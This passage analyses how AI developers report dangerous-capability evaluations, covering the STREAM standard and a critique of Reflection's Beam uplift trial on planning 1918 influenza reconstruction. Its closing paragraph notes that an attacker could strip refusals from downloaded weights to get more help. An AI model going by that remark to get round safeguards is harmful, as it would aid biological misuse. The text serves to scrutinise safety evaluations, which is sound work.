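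STREAM has 28 criteria for what developers should report. These include what scores would rule a capability in or out, whether the developer set those ranges before the test, what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release. Reporting this makes it harder for a developer to present a test as reassuring when one model fails it, then dismiss the test as unrealistic when the next model passes.

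Gupta and colleagues note that no model report had met the standard in full. Even full compliance wouldn't make a test good evidence about users. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its evaluations or risk assessments are badly flawed. STREAM's first version also covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on reporting uplift trials, which would connect a score with what people achieve, so it can't guarantee that those trials are reported adequately.

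### The Beam trial

The developer Reflection, for example, combined these kinds of evidence when it released Beam. It ran benchmarks and refusal tests, then a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available, and an expert graded their plans.

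| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

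The trial can't support that conclusion, because it compared two models without including a group that had no model, so it didn't measure how much either helped. A score of 56 from one person in ten is also not very reassuring, since misuse may depend on the few people who get the most out of a model. None of the ten people with Beam scored that high, but that result is compatible with up to about a quarter of similar people doing so, at the usual 95% confidence level.

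The trial fits Reflection's narrower question of whether Beam adds to the danger from existing open models, and it found no sign that Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does. Even for this question, the difference in scores may partly reflect refusals, since Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If refusals explain Beam's low scores, an attacker who removed them from the downloaded model could get much more help than the participants did.
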